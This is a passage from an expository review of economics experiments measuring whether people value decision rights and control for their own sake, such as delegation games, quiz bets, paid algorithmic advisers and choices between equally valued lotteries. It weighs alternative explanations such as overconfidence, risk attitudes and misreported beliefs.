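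Five of the ten games were copies of the other five with all payoffs and costs doubled. The intrinsic value of the decision right rose with the stakes, and it roughly doubled in the French and Japanese data. With a human delegate, it went from 30 to 53 points in France and from 12 to 27 in Japan. So people weren't just paying a small fixed amount to keep control.

The games also differed in how far the two people's interests clashed. Principals placed a higher intrinsic value on the decision right when the delegate's favourite project was nearly or exactly as good for them as their own. Bartling and colleagues had expected the opposite, because some political scientists define power as getting one's way against opposition.

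This finding counts against the idea that principals were enjoying power over an opponent. However, Ferreira and colleagues warn that the games with less conflict also tended to have higher stakes. When they separated the two statistically, greater conflict still lowered the value in five of their six groups. The exception was Japanese principals with a human delegate, for whom the effect could have been due to chance.

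### Explanations that cancel out

Risk aversion would change the effort a principal demands, but it would not create a gap between her values for the two lotteries, because she is equally cautious in both parts of the experiment. The control lottery is riskier, since the decision-maker loses the cost of her effort if the project fails, so a cautious principal might delegate more readily. If her satisfaction from money grows with its square root, a standard way to model moderate risk aversion, she would demand an effort of only about 35 in Game 1 and value both lotteries at about 129 points.

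The principal's generosity or envy towards the delegate cancels out in the same way, because the lotteries in the second part also paid a randomly matched participant what the delegate would have received. Her feelings about another person's payoff therefore affect both her demand and her valuations.

Uncertainty about the delegate doesn't inflate the measured premium either. The delegation lottery is based on the worst case for the principal, in which the delegate only just meets her demand and picks the project he prefers. If she suspects he might do better than that, delegating looks more attractive and she should demand less, so the measured premium would be too low. In Ferreira and colleagues' French sessions, delegates picked the principal's favourite project in 32% of the games where interests differed.

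This calculation assumes that the principal has the same attitude to risk in both parts. Suppose she is risk neutral when playing against a delegate but risk averse when valuing the lotteries. In Game 1 she would still demand 40, but she would later value the control lottery at about 129 points and the delegation lottery at about 133. The 4-point difference would be counted as intrinsic value even though she has no taste for control.

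Ferreira and colleagues considered this possibility, but it would explain the whole effect only if people were far more cautious in the second part than other experiments suggest. A different model, in which people misjudge probabilities only when valuing gambles, would produce a gap of about 6 points in Japan and 9.5 in France. That could be a fifth to a third of the measured value in most of their groups, so it doesn't explain the whole result, but it is a reason to treat the average as somewhat too high.

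### Explanations that needed separate tests

The person with the decision right also rolled the dice that decided whether the project succeeded. A principal might therefore have kept the right because she believed she would roll better. To check this, Bartling and colleagues measured illusion of control, the belief that one influences an outcome that is independent of one's actions. They also measured loss aversion, since wasted effort might feel like a loss. Neither was related to the intrinsic value of the decision right.

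Ferreira and colleagues repeated both tests. To test for an illusion of control, they asked people what they would pay to stop two rapidly changing electronic dice themselves instead of letting the dice stop automatically. About two-thirds of the principals in France and nearly three-quarters in Japan would pay nothing. Those who offered more did not value decision rights significantly more.

Reciprocity might also explain the premium, if a principal refused to delegate to someone who planned little effort because she resented his laziness. The premium should then be largest among principals with low demands, but Ferreira and colleagues found that it rose with the demand, by 3.5 percentage points for every 10 points of effort. A higher demand automatically makes the delegation lottery better, however, which weakens this evidence against reciprocity. Their experiments with a computer as the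 delegate, described below, are more convincing, because few people would resent a program for low effort.

Confusion is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Participants had to answer control questions before starting, and Bartling and colleagues showed principals both lotteries in each game and let them revise their answers. Ferreira and colleagues also tested participants' abstract reasoning and found similar premiums among high and low scorers. Extreme answers were rare, with about 6% of demands at 1 and 5% at 100.

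But a natural shortcut can still mislead an intelligent participant. She might delegate only to somebody who would try at least as hard as she would. This rule ignores that each person pays for their own effort. She should usually accept less effort from him than she would make herself, because his effort costs her nothing.

The table shows what would happen in the five lower-stakes games if a principal used this shortcut and cared only about her own expected points, not about control itself.

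| Game | Success pays her, with her project / his project | Her best effort | Lowest effort she should accept | Apparent premium if she demands her own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 / 260 | 80 | 40 | 39% |
| 2 | 280 / 235 | 90 | 60 | 22% |
| 1 | 220 / 190 | 60 | 40 | 13% |
| 3 | 180 / 140 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 4 | 220 / 160 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The average is 15%, close to the 16.7% that Bartling and colleagues measured. The apparent premium would also double in points when the stakes double, and it would be largest in the game with no conflict of interest. So the shortcut reproduces the main findings even if people place no intrinsic value on control.

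The demands that Ferreira and colleagues recorded fit this uncomfortably well. When the delegate was a computer, French principals on average chose an effort of 64 for themselves and demanded 64 from it, while Japanese principals chose 63 and demanded 61. A principal who cared only about expected points would choose 66 and demand 48.

Still, the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. It predicts no premium in the games with the greatest conflict, but French principals had a positive premium in all ten games. The chances of success in the two lotteries were identical in only about a fifth of cases, so most principals were not applying the shortcut exactly. And a principal who valued control would also demand more than 48, which could by coincidence bring her demand close to her own effort. Later experimenters avoided the problem more simply, by having people pay to choose between two equally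 good lotteries.

### Teams that agree and teams that don't

If mistakes cause part of the premium, discussing the decision with someone else might reduce it. Buffat and colleagues tested whether teams behave differently by having 30 pairs act as joint principals. Each pair could chat online for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer.

The average premium was 17.6%, almost the same as for individuals, but it varied widely between teams. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each member whether they had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In the 21 "smooth" teams, where both members answered no to both questions, the premium was 8.6%, and in four of the ten games it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the nine "conflict" teams, where at least one member answered yes, the premium was 38.7%.

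The questionnaire seems to reflect how the teams worked. Members of smooth teams agreed on their first proposal for the delegate's minimum effort 89% of the time, compared with 72% in conflict teams. Members of conflict teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal before exchanging any messages about it.

Buffat and colleagues conclude that organisations could make better decisions with teams that work well together. Their comparison is lopsided because it compares the 21 most harmonious teams with all individuals, including those who might have made difficult teammates. Working in a team didn't reduce the premium overall. There were also only nine conflict teams, so a few unusual valuations could have raised their average considerably.

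Even so, a stable taste for control doesn't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of team, since nothing suggests that people who especially like control ended up on the same teams. Perhaps people become more protective of the decision when they have to fight a teammate for influence, or perhaps teams that barely talk give less consistent answers. If the second explanation is right, the choices of smooth teams are closer to what people would want after thinking the matter through, which seems to be a modest premium on control.

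### Replacing the delegate with a computer

Bartling and colleagues could not tell from their experiment why principals valued the decision right. Ferreira and colleagues tried to find out by varying who could receive it. They analysed the decisions of 274 principals (142 in France and 132 in Japan), each of whom faced one of three kinds of delegate.

In the first version, the delegate was another participant, as before. In the second, the delegate was a computer program that always picked the project the principal liked less and chose its effort at random, and nobody else's earnings were at stake. In the third, the same program decided on behalf of a passive participant, who received the delegate's earnings. The table gives the average intrinsic value in points, adjusted for differences between participants. In France, 40 points were worth one euro.

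| Who decides if the principal delegates | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Self-reliance, power, independence | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with no other person affected | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |
| A program acting for a passive participant | Self-reliance, power | 42 | 31 |

Ferreira and colleagues estimated each motive by subtraction. Power over somebody else is the third row minus the second, and independence from other people's decisions is the first row minus the third. In France, power was worth 6 points and independence −1, but neither was distinguishable from zero. In Japan, both were slightly negative. They attributed whatever remained when the principal faced only a program to self-reliance, which they define as a desire to implement one's own decision.

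People still pay a premium to keep a decision when the alternative is a random program, which resentment of a human boss can't explain. The program's randomness apparently can't explain it either. In additional sessions with 172 principals, Ferreira and colleagues compared this program with one that chose a known effort level 95% of the time. Principals did not value the decision significantly less when the program was more predictable.

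Calling the remainder "self-reliance" is more questionable. Power and independence are measured as differences between groups that played the same game, so errors common to all three groups cancel out. Self-reliance is measured as the whole value in the second group, so it includes any such errors. A change in caution between the two parts of the experiment would count as self-reliance, as would the habit of demanding one's own level of effort.

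The null results for the other motives also have wide margins of error. Judging by the standard errors that Ferreira and colleagues report, their data are consistent with a power motive worth up to about 18 points in France, half of what they attribute to self-reliance. They also caution that people may value power for the status it brings, which an anonymous game can't supply. Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for Power* (2017), which Ferreira and colleagues cite for comparison, uses a game designed to study the wish for power over others in its own right, so it is a better test of that motive.

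Principals in Japan gave up less than half as much to keep a decision from a person as from a program. They may have trusted people more. Of the Japanese principals, 51% thought the other player cared about their outcomes, compared with 35% in France, and those who thought so demanded less effort. But such trust doesn't explain why the value of keeping the decision also fell, though less clearly, when a program decided for a passive participant.

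Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the timing of the choice may explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found a dislike of interference instead. In Neri and Rommeswinkel's auction, people bid for the right to decide before they had made the decision. In the delegation game, the principal picks a project and an effort level in every round, before she learns whether her choices will count. She therefore does the work of deciding, and has the experience of it, even when she delegates. By delegating, she gives up having her own plan carried out, and once people have a plan, their wish to see it through may crowd out any dislike of interference.

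In the free-choice tasks in the previous section, by contrast, the forced route involved no choice at all. If Ferreira and colleagues are right, the premium in the delegation game is better evidence about a manager whose finished plan goes unused than about one who never had to make a plan.

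## Betting on oneself: separating control from overconfidence

In the delegation game, participants bought their chances of success with points, so nobody could overrate their own skill. But most decisions people might delegate depend on skill, so an experimenter has to find out what people believe about their own chances and the delegate's.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly. Each participant then chose between betting on her own answer to one question and betting on her partner's answer to a different one. Given these beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. Participants actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

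### The quiz bets

The experiment had 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, according to Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper. The 86 people in the three main groups each looked at 20 logic puzzles for 15 seconds apiece, ten from their own quiz and ten from their partner's. After each puzzle, they estimated the chance that whoever had that puzzle on their quiz would later answer it correctly.

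The participant then made ten decisions. In each one, she chose between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a particular question correctly. The screen showed the chances she had given herself and her partner of answering correctly, but not the questions, so she couldn't change her mind about how hard they were. Her attitude to risk didn't matter because both bets paid $20 or nothing. She had to take the quiz whichever way she bet, so betting on her partner saved her no work.

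Suppose she gives herself a 55% chance and her partner a 60% chance. By her own figures, a bet on herself is worth $11 and a bet on him $12, so she gives up $1 for control if she bets on herself. Now suppose her real chance is only 40%, though she is right about his. Her bet is then worth $8, and she loses $4 in expectation by not betting on him. Overconfidence accounts for $3 of that loss and a preference for control for the other $1.

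In the earlier notation, she believes $B$ is −1, so $d$ is at least 1. In another decision, she might give herself a 55% chance and her partner 70%, and bet on him. She has then refused to pay $3 for control, so her $d$ is between 1 and 3. Owens and colleagues took the midpoint, which here is $2.

This method only works for people who choose as if they had a fixed price for control, which 69 of the 84 participants whom Owens and colleagues analysed individually did. Their average premium was $1.19 per bet. However, using the midpoint assigns a premium to some people who never gave up any money. For example, someone who bets on herself when the chances are equal, and on her partner when his chance is 20 percentage points higher, is assigned a premium of $2. When Owens and colleagues counted such people's premiums as zero, the average fell to $0.62. The 8% to 15% range comes from dividing these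 two averages by the average value of a bet, which was about $8.

On the stricter count, 18 of the 69 people would pay to keep control, six would pay to avoid it and 45 would do neither. Many of the 45 still seemed to prefer control slightly. Of the 26 who faced at least one tie between the two chances, 19 bet on themselves in every tie.

### How large the gap really is

The gap between 56.4% and 64.9% probably overstates the effect. In the working paper, participants in the main groups bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, while their stated beliefs implied 56.3%, a gap of less than four points. The 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22 people who never stated their beliefs. They saw the two questions side by side and picked one to bet on. So the published comparison seems to be between one group's choices and another group's beliefs.

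Owens and colleagues think the smaller gap is an underestimate. With both figures on the screen, a participant who bets on the lower one can see that she is giving up money, which may discourage her. That seems plausible, but the groups also differed in another way. People in the separate group could see the questions when they chose, whereas people in the main groups could not. The difference between 59.9% and 64.9% was also only marginally significant.

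The gap was clearer when participants could keep control without greatly reducing their chance of winning. In the 234 decisions where the two stated chances were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, against a predicted 53.8%. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

Overconfidence was common but affected the bets less than one might expect. Participants expected to answer about six of the ten questions correctly but answered only about four. However, they were nearly as optimistic about their partners, and the decision to bet on oneself or one's partner depends only on the difference between their chances of answering correctly.

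Owens and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about their partners, to check whether people were avoiding odds they found hard to judge. One group saw the partner's own estimate of his chances. Another also saw his score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the same question correctly. The average individual premium was no lower in the better-informed groups. The overall gap almost vanished in the best-informed group, but mainly because a few people kept betting on their partners at a cost. Each of these two groups had fewer than 30 people, too few to settle the question.

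Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they like to be in control of their lives. High scorers bet on themselves slightly less often than low scorers (59% versus 64% of the time), which doesn't fit well with calling the premium a taste for control.

### Paying an algorithm to choose

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used a task at which nobody could be skilled. They recruited 54 people in London and analysed data from the 50 who finished. Participants saw two shapes on each trial and had to pick the better one. A correct pick won £10 rather than nothing in half the trials, and avoided a £10 loss in the other half.

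Participants first practised on 120 pairs of shapes and saw the result each time. The experimenters told them to look for rules, if there were any, that made some shapes better than others. There were none, and every participant's picks were right exactly half the time. The practice showed participants that their own picks were worth £5 on average in the gain trials and −£5 in the loss trials, which was the information they needed to make the most money later.

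In another 120 trials, participants could pick a shape themselves or pay an adviser to do it. The experimenters told them truthfully that the advisers were computer algorithms. Each trial had a new adviser, and the screen showed its success rate (72% on average) and its fee (£3.44 on average). Half the advisers were worth hiring. Participants no longer saw results, so they had nothing to learn by choosing for themselves.

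| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which participants delegated (50% would have been best) | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Kept the choice when delegating was better | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was better | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Average cost per trial | £0.71 | £0.68 |
| Premium, given a true accuracy of 50% | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Premium, given the accuracy participants reported | £2.50 | £3.53 |

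The shortfall in delegation is large, about 1.2 standard deviations for both gains and losses. The premiums in the table come from each participant's indifference point, the adviser value at which they would delegate half the time. For gains, this averaged £8.15, which is £3.15 more than the participant's own pick was worth.

To check for overconfidence, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants at the end how accurate they thought they had been. The average answer was 57%, which was a little too high, and correcting for this overestimate reduced the premiums by about 65p. The adjusted premiums were about 0.8 standard deviations for gains and 0.5 for losses.

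The premium for losses looks larger, but it is less reliable. No adviser could be worth more than £0 on a loss trial, yet the indifference points for losses vary so much that some must lie above £0. The statistical model must therefore have extrapolated values for people who would have turned down every available adviser. The delegation rates don't have this problem, and they were almost identical for gains and losses. This counts against the idea that people delegate decisions to avoid regret when they might lose something. It also differs from Leotti and Delgado's brain-imaging experiment, in which people liked having a choice over gains but, on average, not over losses.

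Participants saw both shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so someone who put her accuracy at 57% overall might have felt sure about some pairs and clueless about others. Keeping the pairs she felt sure about would make sense even if she cared only about money. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), an early draft of the same work, describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Its 26 participants decided whether to delegate before they saw the shapes. They put their own accuracy at 49.9% on average, almost exactly right, and their premiums were still £2.54 for gains and £2.86 for losses.

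The experimenters had led those 26 people to believe that the advisers were earlier participants, and the group delegated on about 30% of trials. In a second early experiment, 25 people who saw the shapes first and believed the same thing delegated on about 25% of trials. So people seem to have been no more reluctant to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, though the samples were small and separate.

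The fees are a more serious complication. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues combined an adviser's accuracy and fee into one expected value, so their analysis can't show whether participants disliked giving up control or disliked paying fees. They also treated the fee as certain, although participants paid it only when the adviser was right. An adviser that was right 90% of the time and charged £5 was worth £4.50 on a gain trial, not the £4 they calculated. Because advisers were slightly better value than they assumed, the true premiums would be a little larger if participants understood the rule.

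The stakes were also low. Participants received the average result of ten trials drawn at random from the 120, so failing to delegate cost each person about 70p in total. Giving up £2.50 on a single trial reduced a person's expected pay by about 2p. People may well pay less for control when a decision matters more to their income.

### Whether participants knew what it cost them

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how accurately they had decided when to delegate. On average, participants' estimates were close to their actual accuracy, which was just under three-quarters of trials. More accurate participants also tended to give higher estimates, after controlling for what each person believed about their own skill. The correlation was 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, though the correlation for gains fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded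 that participants knew they were losing money by keeping control but kept control anyway.

This evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Someone with no idea how well she had done might easily guess 70% or 75%, and a group of such people would be right on average. The correlations are more informative, but they account for only 7% to 14% of the differences between people. Most importantly, admitting to mistakes on a quarter of trials doesn't show that a participant knew which way she had erred. She might have thought that she had hired too many bad advisers, when in fact she had turned down too many good ones. It would have been more telling to ask participants whether they had delegated too often or too rarely, and whether they would change anything. (Even somebody who knows the price of a habit may not endorse the habit, a question for later.)

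### Errors in what people say they believe

Both experiments infer a taste for control from the gap between what people say they believe and what they do, but misreported beliefs could also produce that gap. Suppose a participant privately thinks she has a 62% chance of answering a question correctly but modestly reports 55%. She gives her partner a 60% chance and bets on herself. She has taken what she thinks is the better bet, yet the experimenter records a control premium of $1.

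Random errors are less of a problem because they work in both directions. In the quiz experiment, 26 participants at least once bet on themselves when their stated beliefs favoured their partner, and 15 at least once did the reverse. Some of this is surely noise, but noise doesn't cancel out completely. On average, participants thought their own chances were slightly better than their partners', and errors in their reports will sometimes hide this. Someone who reports a tie is therefore slightly more likely to think her own chances are better than to think her partner's are, and her bets will reflect this.

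Misreporting is a poor explanation for the shapes experiment, because participants would have had to understate their confidence by about 25 percentage points. A participant who cared only about money would need to believe that she picked the right shape about 82% of the time to have the average indifference point for gains. Participants reported that they expected to be right 57% of the time, and they had just been right on half of 120 practice trials.

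### How a liking for control can look like overconfidence

Psychologists and economists often measure overconfidence by letting people bet on themselves. But someone who enjoys such bets will look overconfident even if her beliefs are accurate.

In a 2005 experiment, Hoelzl and Rustichini had participants vote on whether a bonus would go to the half who did best on a vocabulary test or be decided by die rolls that gave each person a 50% chance. When the test was easy and the bonus was real money, 63% voted for the test, which looks like overconfidence. Owens and colleagues calculated that, if their own results applied to this experiment, a preference for control would explain 4.4 to 7.5 of the 13 percentage points above 50%.

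Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, and nearly three-quarters of participants voted for the test. When he asked for their reasons, only people who had voted for the test mentioned control. But people could vote for the test without being overconfident or valuing control. Protte recounts an argument by Benoît and Dubra that more than half of a group can reasonably expect to finish in the top half. For example, suppose the weakest quarter of a group learn from sample questions that they are weak, and the others learn only that they are not. Each of the others then has a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top half. They should all vote for the test, which would give it 75% of the vote even if nobody were overconfident or valued control.

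Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, measured how much a liking for control distorts the beliefs people report. They studied a standard method, which Owens and colleagues had also used. A participant reports her chance of success, $r$, and the computer draws a random number $x$ between 0 and 1. If $x$ is below $r$, she wins a prize only if she succeeds at the task. If $x$ is above $r$, she wins the prize with probability $x$, whether or not she succeeds.

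Someone who cares only about money should report her true belief. If she thinks her chance is 60% but reports 70%, and the computer draws 65%, she ends up with a 60% bet on herself when she could have had a 65% lottery. But suppose that winning through her own performance gives her extra satisfaction, worth a fraction $c$ of the prize. If her true belief is $t$, her report is worth

$$r\,t\,(1+c) + \frac{1-r^2}{2},$$

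where the first term comes from betting on herself and the second from the lottery. This is highest when

$$r = t\,(1+c).$$

So a participant who thinks her chance is 55% and has a $c$ of 0.18 does best by reporting 65%, because a higher report makes her more likely to bet on herself.

In a 2020 working paper, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli asked 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich to report their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz, and analysed 536 of them. They used the standard method for one group. For the other, they replaced the lottery with a bet on a memory task that participants had already done, adjusting the odds to each person's record so that the bet was as likely to pay as the lottery. The second group were therefore betting on themselves whatever they reported, and had no reason to exaggerate for the sake of control.

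People reported an average 64.2% chance of finishing in the top half with the standard method and 54.5% with the new one. Since exactly half finish in the top half, accurate beliefs would average 50%. The standard method showed 14.2 points of overconfidence, and 9.7 of those points, or 68%, disappeared when a higher report no longer gave people more control. Benoît and colleagues estimate that people had exaggerated their reported beliefs by 18% to get more control. The remaining 4.5 points could be real overconfidence or a wish to say flattering things about oneself.

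This implies that the quiz experiment could have missed some of the taste for control. Suppose a participant believes she has a 50% chance but, because her $c$ is 0.1, reports 55%. She gives her partner a 53% chance. A bet on herself feels as good to her as a 55% chance of $20, so she takes it and gives up 60 cents in expected winnings. But it looks like the better bet according to her reports, so the experimenter attributes her choice to overconfidence. In this simple model, her measured premium is always zero, however much she likes control.

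### What remains after both corrections

In the quiz experiment, misreporting out of modesty makes the control premium look too large, and exaggeration for the sake of control makes it look too small. Benoît and colleagues reran the experiment's belief questions with their own participants and found an exaggeration of about three points, which was marginally significant. The correction for exaggeration is therefore probably small, but nobody has measured the correction for modesty.

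Their main comparison is better evidence of a taste for control than either of the bet-and-belief designs, because it doesn't require participants to report their beliefs accurately. They assigned people to the two methods at random, so true beliefs and any modesty or boasting should have been the same on average in both groups. One weakness is that the new method is more complicated. But participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could continue, and it isn't obvious why confusion would make reports more accurate.

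Some of the premium may still reflect attitudes to uncertainty. Nobody can state the exact odds of a bet on oneself, and some people like that uncertainty. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself* describes an experiment in which this liking offset participants' pessimism about their own performance, so that overall they bet neither too much nor too little on themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest instead that people may have kept the choice because delegating felt more uncertain. That doesn't fit their design very well, since the screen showed the adviser's success rate but not the participant's.

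People still seem to value control for its own sake, but how much they value it depends heavily on the task. The estimates range from less than a tenth of expected earnings, on the stricter measure in the quiz experiment, to about half in the shapes experiment, where having control barely reduced people's actual pay.

"Control" may also be the wrong name for this preference. In a second experiment with 196 students, Benoît and colleagues paid some participants for finishing in the bottom half of a quiz they had already taken. These participants' reports implied a 68% chance of finishing in the top half, about the same as the reports of people betting on doing well. If people simply liked their earnings to depend on themselves, those paid for finishing in the bottom half should have exaggerated their chances of doing badly in order to bet on it. Benoît and colleagues infer that people like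 being paid for success about as much as they dislike being paid for failure.

Betting on one's own quiz answer looks more like pride than a wish to decide. A participant who does so can win by being clever, which she can't do by betting on her partner. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers a related interpretation, that people keep control because they want to be the author of what happens to them. Pride in doing well is a less convincing explanation for the shapes experiment. Participants had been right only half the time in the practice rounds and never saw whether their later picks were correct, yet they turned down almost half of the advisers worth hiring.

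## Paying to choose between two equally good lotteries

In the delegation game and the betting experiments, errors in people's stated beliefs or in the values they put on gambles could look like a taste for control. Freundt and colleagues used a simpler method, in which they found two lotteries that a participant liked equally, then asked what she would pay to pick between them instead of letting a stranger pick. On average, people paid about 5% of what the lotteries were worth, but more than a quarter would have paid to have the stranger pick.

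### Finding two lotteries of equal value

Participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, Lottery A paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid 600 points or a larger sum, $X$, with equal chances, and $X$ varied between 1,890 and 2,840 across choices.

Someone who cares only about her average winnings should switch from A to B once $X$ passes 2,100, the point at which B is also worth 1,350 on average. A more cautious person wants extra compensation for B's greater risk. If her satisfaction from money grows with its square root, she will switch at about 2,280.

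An algorithm chose most of the values of $X$ to give the most information about where each participant switched and how consistent she was. Suppose she takes B when $X$ is 2,200 and A when it is 2,180. The algorithm then estimates her indifference point at 2,190 and uses some of the remaining choices to check it. If she takes B at 2,150 but A at 2,250, her consistency score is lower and the estimate of her indifference point is less certain.

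In the second part, the participant saw lottery A next to the version of B that she apparently liked just as much. She then made ten more decisions, each between picking a lottery herself at a stated price and letting an anonymous participant pick for free. Prices went up to 600 points, and in some decisions she would instead receive a bonus for picking.

A participant who cares only about average winnings values both lotteries at 1,350 points. She gets that much on average if the stranger picks, whichever lottery he takes, but only 1,283 if she pays 67 points to pick herself. She can't earn the 67 points back by picking well, because neither lottery is better. The same is true for a cautious participant with her own pair of lotteries, so anything she pays must be for the choice itself.

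### What people paid

Freundt and colleagues analysed data from 1,422 people recruited online in 2021 and 2022, mostly in Europe. They repeated the experiment with about 120 students in a Swiss laboratory, and later ran another online version in which a coin toss replaced the stranger. All payments in the table are in points.

| Who picks if the participant delegates | Average payment to choose | Paid to choose | Paid nothing either way | Paid to delegate | Average payment among those who paid to choose | Average payment among those who paid to delegate |
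|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (online, 1,422 people) | 67 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 184 | 119 |
| A stranger (laboratory, about 120 people) | 43 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 140 | 89 |
| A coin (online, 195 people) | 33 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 152 | 123 |

In the main online experiment, those who paid to choose gave up 14% of the lottery's average value, and those who paid to delegate gave up 9%. (Giving up a bonus for choosing counts as paying to delegate.)

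The average payment was 67 points, but the median was only 12, less than 1% of what the lottery was worth, and in the laboratory the median was zero. Among online participants who paid to choose, half paid 136 points or more, so roughly a quarter of all participants would give up at least a tenth of the lottery's value. This quarter accounts for most of the average payment. Men paid about 34 points more than women, while age, income and education explained very little.

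The online stakes were tiny, with 67 points worth roughly 5p. Each point was worth about five times as much in the laboratory. If people valued choosing at a fixed sum of money, they would have paid about four-fifths fewer points there. They paid only about a third fewer, and even that difference could be due to chance. So the value of choosing seems to grow with the stakes, as it did in the delegation game, although Swiss students may differ from online participants in other ways.

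Even 5% is less than the premiums of 8% to 17% that other researchers found in the quiz bets and the delegation game. Freundt and colleagues think the gap arises because their method removes more of the other reasons for keeping control. Their task also gave participants less to be attached to, because participants had no skill to show off and no favourite option to defend.

### Were the lotteries really equal?

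If the algorithm got a participant's indifference point wrong, she would prefer one of the two lotteries and have a reason to pay for the choice even if she didn't value choice itself. Freundt and colleagues estimated that $X$ was off by an average of 25 points or less for half the participants. B pays $X$ only half the time, so a 25-point error changes its average value by 12.5 points. A participant who cares about average winnings could therefore gain at most 12.5 points by choosing, if the stranger was certain to take the worse lottery, and about 6 if he picked at random.

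Errors of this size can't explain an average payment of 67 points, but they are about as large as the median payment. Some of the people who paid 10 or 20 points may therefore have slightly preferred one of the lotteries and placed no value on choosing itself.

Payments also didn't shrink steadily as the estimates of participants' indifference points got more precise. The least consistent 4% of participants paid 96 points on average, the next group paid 70, and moderately consistent participants paid 44. But the most consistent half of the sample, whose estimates were the most precise, paid 76.

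Freundt and colleagues excluded from this analysis 370 people for whom they could not find an indifference point, many of whom had chosen the same lottery every time. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Online Appendix*, report that these 370 people paid 101 points on average. This makes sense if they preferred one lottery and wanted to be sure of getting it. Including them would raise the overall average only to 74.

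Of the 743 people in Freundt and colleagues' study who kept the choice, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took B. This even split is limited evidence that people were indifferent, because a group in which half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B would split the same way. Better evidence is that people whose version of B had a higher prize were no more likely to take it. If the algorithm had set the prize too high for cautious people, those people would have favoured B.

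Worry about what the stranger might do doesn't seem to explain the payments either. If it did, cautious people should have paid more, because letting the stranger pick can only add uncertainty. Instead, people who described themselves as willing to take risks paid slightly more. People who trusted others less did not pay noticeably more in the full sample, though among the more consistent participants, payments were weakly linked to distrust of other people's decisions.

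### Replacing the stranger with a coin

Participants paid an average of 67 points to avoid delegating the choice to a stranger but 33 to avoid delegating it to a coin, a difference that was probably not due to chance ($p = 0.02$). Delegating gives up the same choice in either case, so the payments should have been equal if people paid only because they liked choosing. The 97 most consistent participants in the coin version paid an average of 15 points, too little to distinguish from zero, while the most consistent participants who faced a stranger paid 76.

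About half of what people paid in the main experiment was apparently to avoid having another person decide for them. Among the most consistent participants, that share was about four-fifths.

These fractions are rough. Freundt and colleagues ran the coin version in August 2023, more than a year and a half after the main experiment, and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. They also left out Americans, who made up nearly a quarter of the January 2022 sample. Leaving them out could matter, because Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found large differences between nine countries in how much people value choosing. The coin version also had only 97 highly consistent people, so their true average could plausibly be as high as 50 points.

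Other evidence suggests that people care who decides for them. *From Partisanship to Preference* (2024) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats were less reluctant to delegate to someone from their own party than to someone from the other. The design ruled out the possibility that people expected a fellow partisan to make choices they would like better. Someone who only enjoyed choosing would have no reason to treat the two delegates differently.

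The coin result seems to conflict with Ferreira and colleagues' delegation-game experiments, where self-reliance was the only motive that mattered and principals in France gave up about as much to avoid delegating a decision to a program as to a person. But it fits their suggestion that having a plan crowds out a dislike of interference, because people in the lottery experiment decided whether to delegate before they picked anything.

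The options themselves may also matter. A principal in the delegation game usually had a favourite project, and the program always picked the other one, so she had reason to resist it even though it wasn't a person. Somebody who likes two lotteries equally may care only about who picks. If so, the delegation game mostly captures a wish to see one's own plan carried out, while the lottery experiment captures more of people's dislike of having decisions made for them.

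### A dislike of randomness

It is harder to tell why people paid 33 points to avoid the coin. They may like making their own choices or, as Freundt and colleagues point out, they may dislike leaving things to chance.

Suppose a coin decides between lottery A and the version of B in which $X$ is 2,100. The participant then wins 600 points with a 37.5% chance, 1,600 with a 37.5% chance and 2,100 with a 25% chance. The average is still 1,350. In the standard theory of choice under risk, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. If $V$ is how much she values a lottery, then

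$$V(\text{coin}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(B) = V(A),$$

because she values A and B equally. She should therefore pay nothing to avoid the coin.

Many people don't follow this theory. Agranov and Ortoleva found in 2017 that 29% of their participants would pay to have a random device choose between lotteries for them, which suggests that they valued the mixture more than either lottery. Machina had noted in 1985 that people could also value the mixture less. A participant who did would pay to avoid the coin even if she didn't care about autonomy. She might also pay to avoid the stranger, since she can't predict what he will pick.

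Some of the results fit this explanation. In this experiment, 27% of participants paid to delegate to a stranger, close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%. People who like mixing should also switch between A and B when the two are nearly equal, which would make them look moderately consistent in the first part of the experiment. Moderately consistent participants paid the least to choose, and 34% of them paid to delegate, compared with 22% of the most consistent participants.

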